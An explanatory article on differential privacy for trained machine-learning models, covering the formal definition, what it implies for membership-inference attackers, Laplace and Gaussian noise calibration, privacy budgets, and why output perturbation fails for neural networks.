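# Differential privacy as a way to bound what a released model reveals about one training record

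## What does differential privacy promise about one training record?

Differential privacy is a mathematical definition of what it means for a published result to reveal little about any one of the records behind it. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues proposed it in their 2006 paper *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* as a way to publish totals and averages from statistical databases, such as hospital admissions or survey returns, without exposing the people in them. The US Census Bureau adopted it for the 2020 census, and developers have also applied it to machine learning, where the published result is a trained model.

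Totals and averages need protection because they can reveal information about individuals. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) gives the example of asking a medical database how many patients have the sickle cell trait, then how many patients not named X have it. Both answers are counts over many people, but subtracting one from the other reveals whether Mr X has the trait. Removing names doesn't help much either. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that ZIP code, birth date and sex were enough to single out 87% of respondents in the 1990 US census.

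### Records, weights and answers

A neural network is a large formula whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training. The developer gathers records, each a single item of training data such as a table row, a text sequence or a document, and chooses a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on a record. For a language model, the loss is high when the model assigned a low probability to the word that came next. For each record, the training program computes a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest. It usually averages the gradients over a batch of records, moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats this with the next batch many thousands of times. Every record therefore affects the weights, and ordinary training sets no limit on how much difference one record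 makes to their final values.

Once a model is trained, the developer can either release the weights, which lets anyone run, probe and alter the model, or keep them on a server and return only answers. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) treats these as separate points of exposure. Releasing the weights exposes more, because anyone who has them can compute any answer the model can give.

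A model can leak information about a training record in two main ways. Membership inference means working out from the model whether the record was in its training data, and extraction means getting the model to reproduce text from that data. Membership alone can be sensitive, because knowing that someone's record came from a clinic for one disease suggests that they have the disease. Dwork and Roth recount an early case from genetics, in which researchers published how common certain gene variants were among patients with a disease, assuming that such averages were safe. A technique from forensic DNA work could then determine whether a particular person was in the study. Extraction is more drastic and usually reveals membership too, because a model that reproduces a long, unguessable passage was almost certainly trained on it.

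### The definition

Two datasets, D and D′, are neighbouring if they differ in exactly one record. The developer chooses what counts as one record, such as a single document or everything a person wrote. Some writers let neighbours differ by adding or removing a record, others by replacing one record with another. Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that a replace-one guarantee is about twice as strong as an add-or-remove guarantee with the same numbers, because a replacement amounts to a removal plus an addition. Figures from the two conventions therefore can't be compared directly.

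Next take a mechanism M, a randomised procedure that receives a dataset and publishes a result. For a released model, M is the whole training run and the result is the weights. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Differential privacy requires that Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ, where M is the training algorithm and D and D′ are datasets that differ in one record. The left side is the probability that training on D produces weights in S. S can be any set of results, such as all the weights with which the model correctly completes "Anna Berg's phone number is". The probability on the right is that of the same outcome after training on D′, which might be D without the record that contains Anna Berg's number. Apart from δ (delta), a small extra allowance,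 the two probabilities may differ by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. This factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and about 7.4 at ε = 2. The limit applies to both increases and decreases in probability because D and D′ can swap places in the formula. If both ε and δ are zero, the two distributions are identical and the model can learn nothing from any data. The 2006 definition had no δ. A relaxation from the same year added it, and machine learning mostly uses the relaxed form because Gaussian noise, its usual tool, cannot meet the strict one.

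A survey technique from 1965 satisfies the definition. An interviewer asks an embarrassing yes-or-no question. The respondent tosses a coin in private, tells the truth on heads, and on tails answers according to a second toss. The respondent therefore gives the true answer with probability 3/4 and the false one with probability 1/4. If the respondent's secret were the opposite, the probability of a "yes" would change by a factor of three, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, and δ is zero. A single "yes" doesn't prove that the respondent's true answer is yes, but the interviewer can use the known odds of the coin to estimate how many people in the sample have the secret.

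The probabilities in the formula come from the mechanism's random choices, as Dwork and Roth stress, and the data are treated as fixed. Differential privacy is therefore a property of a procedure, so nobody can check for it by inspecting a finished file of weights, just as nobody can tell from a single "yes" whether the respondent tossed a coin. A procedure with no randomness fails the definition unless it publishes the same output whatever the data.

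The inequality must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including datasets nobody has collected, so it applies to the most unusual record anyone could add as well as to the majority that are easy to hide. It also does not depend on what an attacker knows. It holds against someone with unlimited computing power who has every record but one, and it still holds if that person later obtains another database.

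### What an attacker can conclude

Membership inference is a statistical test, and *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) sets it up as one. The attacker looks at the published result and decides between two hypotheses, that the record was in the data and that it was not. Write α for the false-alarm rate, the probability of declaring the record present when it is absent, and β for the miss rate, the probability of overlooking it when it is there. Now let S be the set of results that lead the attacker to declare the record present. With the record in the data, the result falls in S with probability 1 − β; without it, with probability α. Putting these into the definition gives

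1 − β ≤ e^ε · α + δ

To identify most of the records that were in the training data, an attacker must accept some false positives, and more of them as ε gets smaller. The inequality holds for every possible test because the definition covers every set of outputs S.

The same bound limits how confident an attacker can become that the record was in the data. By Bayes' rule, an attacker who sees a result multiplies the prior odds that the record was included by the ratio of the two probabilities of that result, and with a negligible δ this ratio is at most e^ε. If the attacker starts at even odds and ε is 2, the odds can rise to at most 7.4 to 1, a confidence of about 88%. *Quantifying identifiability to choose and audit ε in differentially private deep learning* (2021) gives the general formula for even odds, 1/(1 + e^−ε). *Interpreting Epsilon of Differential Privacy in Terms of Advantage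 in Guessing* (2019) covers other starting points; with the same ε, an attacker who starts at 1% can reach at most about 7%. Some mechanisms reach the limit. If the survey respondent used a biased coin that allowed ε = 2, the true answer would come out 88% of the time, and an interviewer with no prior opinion should believe the reported answer with 88% confidence.

The calculation assumes an attacker who knows all the other records or sees no connection between them and this one. If whole families join a study together, evidence about a sister is also evidence about her brother. Nor is δ exactly the probability that the ε bound fails, though people often read it that way. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proves that δ can be converted into such a probability if ε is raised slightly.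 By the paper's formula, a mechanism with ε = 2 and δ of one in a million keeps the ratio within the factor for ε = 2.1, except with a probability of at most about twelve in a million. In the paper's simulations of Gaussian noise, the bounds on belief failed several orders of magnitude less often than the theoretical worst case.

### Why an average will not do

Statisticians already had simpler measures of how far apart two distributions are. To explain why these are inadequate, Dwork and colleagues use a deliberately bad mechanism that publishes one randomly chosen row of the database.

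A small statistical difference between output distributions does not guarantee privacy. For example, a mechanism could publish one patient's full record each time it runs, drawn at random from a database of a million patients. Changing one patient's record alters the output only if that record is drawn, which happens one time in a million. Statistical difference is the largest gap in the probability of any event, so between the distributions before and after the change it is only 1/n, where n is the number of records.

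A stricter limit on the difference in probabilities would not fix the problem. If changing one record could only shift probabilities by much less than 1/n, then changing all n records, one after another, would shift them by almost nothing in total, and the release would reveal almost nothing about the data. Any useful release therefore needs an allowance of about 1/n, which also permits publishing a row chosen at random. Differential privacy rules this out by limiting the ratio of the probabilities. If D and D′ differ in row i, the result "row i, with the contents it has in D" has probability 1/n under D and zero under D′, so no finite ε can bound the ratio. In the journal version of the same paper, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017) call the alternative a "lottery" philosophy, which sacrifices a few individuals on every run because each one's chance of being drawn is small.

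Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, use the random-row example to warn about the hypothesis-testing reading. The additive measure guarantees that 1 − β ≤ α + 1/n. In words, this sounds just like the differential privacy bound, since in both cases the test reports the record as present at nearly the same rate whether or not it is there. The difference matters when α, the false-alarm rate, is zero. Under differential privacy with δ = 0, a test that never raises a false alarm never detects the record. Under the additive measure, such a test can still detect it with probability 1/n, so among n patients, one on average may be exposed with certainty.

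Because δ is an additive allowance, a δ of 1/n would permit publishing one of the n records at random, so practitioners set δ far below 1/n. Kasiviswanathan and Smith put the threshold for a meaningful guarantee lower still, at about ε²/n. With the common noise mechanisms, protection weakens gradually instead of failing completely for a randomly chosen record. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that with Gaussian noise, each smaller δ has a larger but still finite ε.

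### From weights to answers

Processing a published result cannot weaken the guarantee, as long as the processing doesn't use the data again. This property is called post-processing. To prove it, let g be any operation on the weights, such as querying the model, compressing it, or running an extraction attack on it. For any set T of outcomes of g, let S be the set of all weights that g maps to an outcome in T. The probability that the outcome is in T equals the probability that the weights are in S, and the definition already limits how much one record can change that probability. If g uses its own randomness, the argument holds for each fixed value of that randomness, and therefore for the average over all values.

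A guarantee on the weights therefore covers every answer the model will ever produce, and a billion answers use no more of the privacy budget than one. It also covers attacks that do not exist yet. Cyffers thinks this matters especially in machine learning, because nobody fully understands how models memorise, and a privacy score based on known attacks may not hold against future ones. But a guarantee that covers only the model's answers does not protect the weights if they leak later.

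The condition about not looking at the data again is easy to break. A developer uses the data again by training the released model further on the same records, or by connecting the model to a search tool that fetches the original documents. Either use counts against the privacy budget.

### Facts about a population

Dwork and colleagues illustrate the limit of the promise with a smoker, X. Someone who knows nothing of medicine may not change their estimate of X's risk of heart disease on learning that X smokes. If they then learn from the database that smoking and heart disease are correlated, they can better predict whether X will develop heart disease. Dwork and colleagues hold that this should not count as a violation of privacy. The correlation could be learned from the database whether or not it included X's record.

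Differential privacy limits the added risk a person takes on by contributing their data. Tore Dalenius proposed a stricter standard in 1977, that a database should reveal nothing about an individual that could not be learned without it. Dwork's *Differential Privacy* proved that no general method can achieve this, and that a version of the problem affects even people who are not in the database. Kasiviswanathan and Smith make the weaker promise exact by comparing what an attacker concludes from the actual release with what the attacker would conclude if a default value had replaced the person's data. For small ε, the two sets of conclusions are close, whatever the attacker believed beforehand. An insurer might still raise every smoker's premium after reading a differentially private study of smoking, but it would have reached nearly the same conclusions if any one participant's data had been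 replaced.

The 2020 census led to a dispute over this distinction. Kenny and colleagues predicted the ethnicity of roughly 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. The predictions were about as accurate with the privacy-protected census figures as with the 2010 figures, and Kenny and colleagues doubted that the protection worked for everyone. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, replied that the predictor had learned how names and places correlate with ethnicity. The prediction for a voter can change when she moves across the country, which would be unlikely to happen if it came from her own census form.

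The reply is correct under the definition, though it may not console the voter. Dwork and Roth concede that the study may harm the smoker, whose premiums can rise. Differential privacy limits only disclosures that result from including a person's record, so it does not cover a harmful inference that would have been possible without that record. Ponomareva and colleagues note that it also does not address questions of consent.

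A language model may learn from thousands of records that smokers like X run a higher risk of heart disease, and it would still learn this if any one of those records were removed. If only one training record contained X's cardiology report, ε and δ limit the probability that the model reproduces the report word for word. A phone number that appears in forty documents is an intermediate case, because removing one copy may change the model very little.

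## How does a sensitivity bound set the amount of noise?

A mechanism satisfies the definition if its randomness hides the largest change that one record could make. In the same 2006 paper, Dwork and colleagues showed how to do this by calculating the most that one record can change the exact answer, then adding random noise in proportion to that maximum change. The method works for any function that takes a dataset and returns numbers, from a single count to a table with thousands of cells, provided that the maximum change is finite.

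### Sensitivity

Let f be a function that returns d numbers, which together form a vector with d coordinates. The sensitivity of f is the most that its value can change between any two neighbouring datasets D and D′. There are two common ways to measure the change:

L1 sensitivity: Δ₁ = max ( |f₁(D) − f₁(D′)| + … + |f_d(D) − f_d(D′)| )

L2 sensitivity: Δ₂ = max √( (f₁(D) − f₁(D′))² + … + (f_d(D) − f_d(D′))² )

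L1 sensitivity adds up the sizes of the changes in all the coordinates, while L2 sensitivity is the straight-line distance between the two vectors. If the largest change a record can cause is 3 in one coordinate and 4 in another, then Δ₁ is 7 and Δ₂ is 5. For a function that returns a single number, the two sensitivities are equal.

Both maxima are taken over every possible pair of neighbouring datasets, so an analyst can calculate the sensitivity from the formula for f alone, before opening the data file. Publishing the sensitivity therefore reveals nothing about the records.

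### Laplace noise

The Laplace distribution with scale λ has the density h(y) = (1/2λ) · e^(−|y|/λ). It peaks at zero and falls away equally on both sides, shrinking by a factor of e, about 2.7, with every further distance λ. The Laplace mechanism computes f(D) and adds a separate random draw from this distribution to each coordinate, with the scale

λ = Δ₁ / ε

To see why this gives ε-differential privacy, start with a function that returns one number. The mechanism publishes the value t with density h(t − f(D)) if the dataset is D, and with density h(t − f(D′)) if it is D′. The ratio of the two is

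exp( (|t − f(D′)| − |t − f(D)|) / λ ) ≤ exp( |f(D) − f(D′)| / λ ) ≤ exp( Δ₁ / λ ) = e^ε

The first step uses the triangle inequality, by which the distances from t to two points differ by at most the distance between those points. Since the limit holds at every t, it also holds for the total probability of any set of results, as the definition requires when δ is zero. For a vector, the ratios for each coordinate multiply, so their exponents add and the limit depends on the L1 distance between f(D) and f(D′), which is why Laplace noise is scaled to L1 sensitivity.

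In the 2006 paper, Dwork and colleagues call λ the standard deviation of the Laplace noise, but the standard deviation is √2 · λ, as they write in the journal version. The error doesn't affect the proof, which uses only the density. However, a programmer who took the wording literally and generated noise with standard deviation Δ₁/ε would add too little, and the real ε would be about 1.4 times the intended one.

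### Counts, histograms and averages

One record can change a count of the patients in a database who have the sickle cell trait by at most 1, so with ε = 0.5 the noise has a scale of 2 and a standard deviation of about 2.8. The published count is within 6 of the true count 95% of the time. The size of the database doesn't affect the amount of noise, so a count of 4 gets as much as a count of 40,000, enough to make the smaller count unreliable.

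The coin-tossing survey, whose ε is about 1.1, gives the same kind of guarantee but with much more noise. With 10,000 respondents, its estimate of the number of people with the secret has a standard deviation of about 87. If the respondents instead gave true answers to someone they trusted, who added Laplace noise to the total with the same ε, the standard deviation would be 1.3. Dwork and colleagues note that the gap between the two methods grows with the square root of the number of people.

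A histogram sorts records into bins and counts the records in each, for example patients by US state. Replacing one patient with another can lower the count for Ohio by one and raise the count for Texas by one, so the L1 sensitivity is 2, regardless of the number of bins. At ε = 0.5, every count gets noise of scale 2/0.5 = 4. If neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing a record, as in the journal version, only one count can change, and the sensitivity drops to 1. Earlier methods treated each bin as a separate question and needed noise that grew with the square root of the number of bins. The reduction in noise is largest for detailed cross-tabulations, which often have more cells than people.

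Averages can need even less noise. Suppose 10,000 patients have ages between 0 and 100. Replacing one patient changes the average age by at most 100/10,000, or 0.01 years, so at ε = 0.5 the noise scale is 0.02 years, about a week. With only 100 patients, it would be two years. The noise shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the ordinary sampling error of an average shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so in a large enough study the privacy noise becomes the smaller source of error. If neighbours differ by adding or removing a record, n depends on who is in the data. An analyst can then publish a noisy total and a noisy count and divide the total by the count. The division is post-processing, so it causes no further privacy loss.

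All of this assumes a known range of values. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that a total or average of values with no upper limit has infinite sensitivity, because the extra record could be arbitrarily large. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) describes real data as messy and often unbounded, and concludes that analysts must enforce the limits that the mathematics assumes. A hospital publishing its average bill might count every bill above $50,000 as exactly $50,000. A lower cap means less noise but pulls the average further below its true value. The hospital can't set the cap at the largest bill in its files, because the noise would then depend on that one patient's bill.

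Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues (2022) found in *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* that, even with a cap, computer arithmetic can make one person's effect on a sum much larger than the sensitivity formula suggests. They found that nearly all the software libraries for differential privacy added too little noise as a result. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. In many programming languages, a whole number that exceeds the largest storable value wraps round to the most negative one, so one extra record can turn a huge positive total into a huge negative one.

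### Gaussian noise

The Gaussian mechanism adds noise from a normal distribution to each coordinate. In its classical form, for ε below 1, the standard deviation is

σ = Δ₂ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

For the sickle cell count, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, σ is about 10.6. This is nearly four times the standard deviation of the Laplace noise, even though the guarantee is weaker.

Gaussian noise gives a weaker guarantee because of its tails. If the true answers for D and D′ differ by Δ, the logarithm of the density ratio at a result t is Δ/σ² times the distance from t to the midpoint between the two answers. This logarithm keeps growing as t moves outwards, whereas with Laplace noise it stops at ε. No finite ε therefore covers every result, and δ has to cover the most extreme ones. In the example, the logarithm passes 0.5 when t is about 56 away from the midpoint. Noise that large in the relevant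 direction occurs less than once in ten million runs, although δ allows for one in a million, so the classical formula adds more noise than necessary.

Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, replaced it with an exact condition. Write Φ(x) for the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. The mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private if and only if

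Φ( Δ₂/2σ − εσ/Δ₂ ) − e^ε · Φ( −Δ₂/2σ − εσ/Δ₂ ) ≤ δ

This is the original definition applied to the worst possible set S, which contains the results whose density ratio exceeds e^ε. The first term is the probability of that set under one dataset, and the second is e^ε times its probability under the neighbour. There is no simple formula for σ, but a computer can find the smallest value that works by repeatedly halving an interval. For the sickle cell count, this σ is about 8.06, which cuts the variance by about 40%.

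With this smaller σ, the ratio exceeds e^0.5 in about 36 runs per million, even though δ is one in a million. The guarantee still holds because δ has to cover only the excess, and in most of those runs the ratio is just slightly too high.

The exact condition also works for ε above 1, where the classical formula has no proof. Balle and Wang show that for large ε, σ must be at least Δ₂/√(2ε). This bound shrinks more slowly than the 1/ε in the classical formula, so the formula gives too little noise once ε is large enough.

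### Why long vectors favour Gaussian noise

Laplace noise is the better choice for one count, but the comparison changes when one record can affect many numbers at once. If each of d coordinates can change by 1, the L1 sensitivity is d, but the L2 sensitivity is only √d. With a million coordinates, the L1 sensitivity is a million and the L2 sensitivity is a thousand.

In *The magic of Gaussian noise*, the privacy blogger Ted considers a hospital that wants to publish how many patients have visited each of 50 kinds of specialist. One patient might have visited them all, so the L1 sensitivity is 50, and at ε = 1 the Laplace noise has a scale of 50 and a standard deviation of about 71. The L2 sensitivity is √50, about 7.1, and at the same ε with δ = 10⁻⁵ the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 26.4. In Ted's comparison, Gaussian noise becomes the better choice once a patient can affect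 about eight counts. In the histogram of states, each patient appears in only one bin, so Laplace noise remains better however many bins there are.

The amount of Gaussian noise needed depends on the straight-line distance between f(D) and f(D′). Rotating the axes doesn't change the distribution of independent Gaussian noise of equal size in every coordinate. We can therefore rotate them until f(D) and f(D′) differ along a single axis, which reduces the problem to one number that changes by the straight-line distance between the two. This argument fails for Laplace noise because its surfaces of equal density have corners on the axes, so rotation changes the distribution. Gaussian noise also produces fewer extreme values. On average, 849 out of a million Laplace draws fall more than five standard deviations from the centre, while a million Gaussian draws will probably all fall within that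 distance. Both properties matter in machine learning, where a gradient has one coordinate for every weight.

Even when calibrated exactly, Gaussian noise adds more error than necessary. In *Mind the Gap*, Liu, Selvi and Wiesemann (2026) instead draw noise from a mixture of Gaussians centred at multiples of the sensitivity, with less weight on those further from zero. This roughly halves the expected error of the ordinary Gaussian mechanism, and in some settings closes up to 99% of the gap to the best possible noise, but it works only when the answer is a single number. Liu and colleagues say practitioners stay with the plain Gaussian because it is simple, it rarely produces large errors, and the total privacy loss over many releases is easy to bound tightly.

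The mechanism's owner can publish σ, and analysts can use it to remove some of the noise from the results. Balle and Wang tried this on a map of New York taxi pick-ups and drop-offs at 3,784 road junctions. They assumed that no driver made more than five trips in an hour, which the data's owner can enforce by discarding extra trips, and set the L2 sensitivity to 5. The noisy map was hard to read, but smoothing it along the road network, a form of post-processing, made the traffic pattern visible again.

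### Spending a budget

Analysts usually ask more than one question of the same data. By a rule called basic composition, if one mechanism has parameters (ε₁, δ₁) and a second, run on the same data with fresh randomness, has (ε₂, δ₂), then publishing both results is (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-differentially private. When both δs are zero, this follows because the probability of a pair of results is a product of two probabilities. One record can change these by factors of at most e^ε₁ and e^ε₂, so it can change their product by a factor of at most e^(ε₁ + ε₂). The rule still holds if the analyst chooses the second question after seeing the first answer.

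Because the ε values of separate answers add up, ε can be treated as a budget. The data's owner sets a total, subtracts the ε of each answer, and stops answering when the next question would exceed what remains. The values also add up when different owners publish results without coordinating. Dwork and colleagues give the example of two hospitals with overlapping patients. If each hospital publishes results with the same ε, a patient of both has a guarantee of 2ε.

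The attack on Mr X subtracted one exact count of sickle cell carriers from another. If both counts carry Laplace noise of scale 2, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 4, while the true difference is either 0 or 1. The two noisy counts together have an ε of at most 1.

Asking the same question repeatedly is more dangerous. The average of a thousand answers, each with fresh noise of scale 2, has a standard deviation of only 0.09, so rounding it gives the exact count. Basic composition puts the total ε at 500, which gives no practical protection. Changing the kind of noise cannot fully solve the problem because, as Dwork and Roth stress, giving too many overly accurate answers destroys privacy under any method. Dinur and Nissim proved a version of this in 2003. Their result, as Dwork and colleagues recount it, is that an attacker who can ask for counts over any subset of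 the records can rebuild almost the entire database unless the errors are very large.

Basic composition can also overstate the privacy loss from related queries. If an analyst treats the 50 state counts as separate queries and splits ε = 0.5 equally among them, each query gets 0.01 and needs noise of scale 100. Treating them as one histogram needs noise of scale 4, because the sensitivity calculation accounts for each patient living in only one state. Adding up the ε values also overstates the privacy loss for training runs with thousands of noisy steps, so developers use tighter composition rules.

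Dwork and colleagues describe the budget ε as a policy choice and sensitivity as a property of f. If the noise makes an answer useless, the analyst can accept a larger ε, collect more records, or ask a question with lower sensitivity, but cannot simply declare a lower sensitivity. Liu and colleagues list some values of ε that organisations have chosen. Google trained its language model VaultGemma with ε = 2, Apple set ε = 4 for emoji suggestions, and LinkedIn reportedly used 14.4 for its labour market statistics. The US Census Bureau approved 19.61 for its 2020 redistricting data, which in theory lets one record change the probability of a result by a factor of more than 300 million. These values are hard to compare directly, partly because Apple randomises each person's data before collecting it.

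### Which functions have low sensitivity

Sensitivity is easiest to bound for sums of bounded values, and many statistics consist of such sums. The covariance matrix, for example, has d² entries that record how d attributes vary together. If the absolute values of each record's attributes add up to at most γ, replacing one of the n records changes the matrix by at most 8γ²/n in L1 distance, however large d is.

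Dwork and colleagues also found functions of low sensitivity that are not sums. One family counts how many records would have to change before a dataset had some property. Changing one record changes this count by at most 1. If the records are the links in a social network, for example, an analyst can publish roughly how many links would have to disappear before the network split in two. The noise then hides whether any one link exists, though not necessarily everything about a person who has hundreds of them.

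A more general test uses sampling. Suppose a randomised algorithm estimates f while reading each record with probability at most α, and on every dataset its estimate is within r of the true value with probability greater than (1 + α)/2. Then the sensitivity of f is at most 2r. Intuitively, if an algorithm can usually get close to the answer without reading a given record, that record can't change the answer much.

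To prove this, take two datasets D and D′ that differ only in record i, and consider only the runs in which the algorithm does not read that record. In those runs it behaves identically on both datasets. The algorithm skips record i with probability at least 1 − α, so even if every run that read it gave an estimate within r of the true value, more than half of the runs that skipped it must do so too. This is true for both datasets, and two events that each have a probability above one half must overlap, so some estimate lies within r of both f(D) and f(D′). The two true values are therefore at most 2r apart.

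The bound is often loose. A 1% sample of a million patients will estimate the share who smoke to within half a percentage point more than half the time, so the lemma shows that the sensitivity is at most one percentage point. The actual sensitivity is one in a million, which is ten thousand times smaller. The converse of the lemma is false, because a function can have low sensitivity even if a small sample can't estimate it. Dwork and colleagues use error-correcting codes to construct a function that has sensitivity 1 but reveals nothing about its value until nearly all the records have been read.

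Because a sensitivity bound must hold on every dataset, some familiar statistics require too much noise to be useful. In a group of 101 patients, 51 aged 0 and 50 aged 100, the median age is 0, but replacing one patient aged 0 with one aged 100 raises it to 100. The median's sensitivity is therefore 100, as large as its whole range, and the noise added by the Laplace mechanism would obscure it. In most real populations, changing one person's age hardly moves the median, so later methods fit the noise to the actual dataset, as Dwork and colleagues describe in the journal version. These methods need extra care because the amount of noise can itself reveal a record. One of them, propose-test-release, first runs a differentially private test of whether the function is stable around the actual dataset, and adds the smaller amount of noise only if the test indicates that it is. This requires a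 way to measure how much the function's value would change if the data were slightly different, which is straightforward for a median but much harder for the weights of a neural network.

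## Why not add the noise to a trained model's weights?

Training is a function that takes a dataset and returns a long list of numbers, the weights. The simplest way to make a released model private would therefore be to train it as usual and add noise to the finished weights. Researchers call this output perturbation. The developer wouldn't have to change the training program, and because of post-processing, the protection would cover every answer the model gives. To set the amount of noise, the developer would still need the L2 sensitivity, here the greatest possible distance between the weights trained on D and those trained on D′. For some simple models this distance has a short formula. For neural networks, nobody seems to have found a bound small enough to be useful.

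### A bound for regularised linear models

Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, derived a formula for linear classifiers. Such a model multiplies each feature of a record by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses between two classes according to whether the total is positive or negative. A record consists of a feature vector x and a label y, which is +1 or −1. Training finds the weight vector f that minimises

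J(f, D) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(yᵢ f·xᵢ) + Λ · N(f)

The first term is the average loss over the n records. The second is a regulariser, which penalises large weights to keep the model from fitting its data too closely. N(f) is usually half the squared length of f, and Λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. Logistic regression has this form. It is a standard way to predict yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient will return to hospital.

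Replacing one record moves the minimising weights by at most

Δ₂ ≤ 2 / (nΛ)

The bound requires every feature vector to have length at most 1, which the developer can enforce by rescaling. The loss must be convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards, and it must have a slope everywhere that never exceeds 1 in size. The regulariser must also have a slope everywhere, and it must curve upwards in every direction at least as strongly as half the squared length of the weight vector does. Together, these conditions make J bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point and sides that steepen at a rate of at least Λ.

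The proof starts at the lowest point of the old bowl, where the gradient of J is zero. Swapping one record for another removes one contribution to the gradient and adds another, each of length at most 1/n, so the gradient of the new J at that point has length at most 2/n. The new bowl's sides steepen at a rate of at least Λ, so at a distance r from its lowest point, the gradient has length at least Λr. If r is the distance between the two lowest points, then Λr is at most 2/n, and r is at most 2/(nΛ).

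One record changes the weights less when there are more records or a stronger regulariser. Without a regulariser, there is no bound on how far one record can move the weights. If a straight line separates the two classes perfectly, the logistic loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so the best weights are infinitely large, and adding one mislabelled record can make them finite. When a loss is convex but its slope doesn't keep steepening away from the minimum, the algorithm in *Output Perturbation for Differentially Private Convex Optimization* (2021) adds a regulariser so that it does. A large Λ, however, pulls the weights towards zero and away from the best fit.

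Suppose n is 100,000 and Λ is 0.01. The sensitivity is then 0.002, and at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶ the classical Gaussian formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 0.021 for each weight. With 100 weights, the noise vector has a length of about 0.2. The trained weights of a logistic regression with these settings have a length of at most about 12, because a model with all its weights at zero has a J of 0.69 and the trained model's J can't be higher. With a billion weights, the noise vector would have a length of about 670, more than fifty times that limit.

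A linear classifier can tolerate even this much noise. Its score for a record is the sum of the features times the weights, and because the feature vector has length at most 1, the errors in the individual weights largely cancel. The error in the score has a standard deviation of at most 0.021, however many weights there are. The strict definition, with δ = 0, is harder to satisfy in high dimensions. To satisfy it, Chaudhuri and colleagues add noise with a random direction and a random length that averages 2d/(nΛε), where d is the number of weights. In the example, the average length is 0.4 for 100 weights and four million for a billion weights.

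The bound also assumes that training finds the exact minimum, but a real program stops close to it. If every run stops within a distance τ of its minimum, the sensitivity can grow by up to 2τ, so the developer has to know τ and add enough noise to cover the increase. Chaudhuri and colleagues also tried adding the noise to the objective J before minimising it, which generally gave more accurate classifiers at the same ε. That method also requires the objective to be convex, and it further limits how sharply the loss may curve.

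### Why the proof fails for neural networks

The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) explains that training on a convex loss eventually reaches the single best solution, whereas a neural network can have many optima and each run may end at a different one. One record could change which optimum training reaches, and the distance between optima doesn't shrink as the dataset grows.

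Some of these optima are the same network with its neurons in a different order. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, together with their connections, leaves the network's outputs unchanged but can move the weight vector a long way. Because the developer publishes the weights, output perturbation would need enough noise to mask this distance too.

Network training also isn't guaranteed to reach a minimum. It stops after a chosen number of steps, at a point that depends on the path it took. A developer could try to bound the gap between two runs step by step, but without convexity a step may widen the gap. If each step can widen it by 1%, the bound grows by a factor of about 10⁴³ over 10,000 steps. This is a valid bound on the sensitivity, but adding the noise it requires would make the model useless.

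The developer could impose another valid bound by shrinking any weight vector longer than some limit R to length R before adding noise. No two of the resulting vectors could be more than 2R apart. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, each weight would then get noise with a standard deviation of about 21R, although the whole vector has length at most R.

Suppose someone nevertheless proved a sensitivity of 0.002 for a large network, as in the linear example. The noise required would again be 0.021 per weight. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) describes a common initialization scheme in which the weights of a layer with 4,096 inputs start with a standard deviation of about 0.022. The noise would be nearly as large as those weights, and the errors would pass through one layer after another. A useful bound for a large network would therefore have to be much smaller than the one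 for the linear model.

Steinke and Steinke (2025), in *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics*, describe sensitivity bounds as "often large or simply unknown". One of their examples of code too complicated to analyse is a program that trains a model and returns its predicted label for one fixed item. Releasing a model publishes all of its weights rather than the single label in this example.

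### How far a tiny change can move a network

Three sets of experiments indicate how far apart two nearly identical training runs can end up. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They fixed every source of randomness, including the starting weights and the order of the images. Then they changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that 32-bit numbers allow, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, and trained the network again.

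After one pass through the training images, the accuracies of the two networks differed by 0.18 percentage points. After three passes, they differed by more than ten points. Both networks finished with about 90% accuracy, but they made different mistakes. Summers and Dinneen repeated the experiment 100 times, changing a randomly chosen weight each time, and found that two such networks gave different answers on 10.6% of the test images on average. When they varied all the sources of randomness at once, the figure was 10.7%. For a small language model, disagreement was 17.7% after the tiny change to one weight and 17.4% after varying all the sources of randomness.

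In the same test on linear models, the weights stayed extremely close throughout training and no test prediction changed. Adding a single hidden layer was enough to produce the instability. The results therefore match the mathematical distinction between models with a convex loss and models without one.

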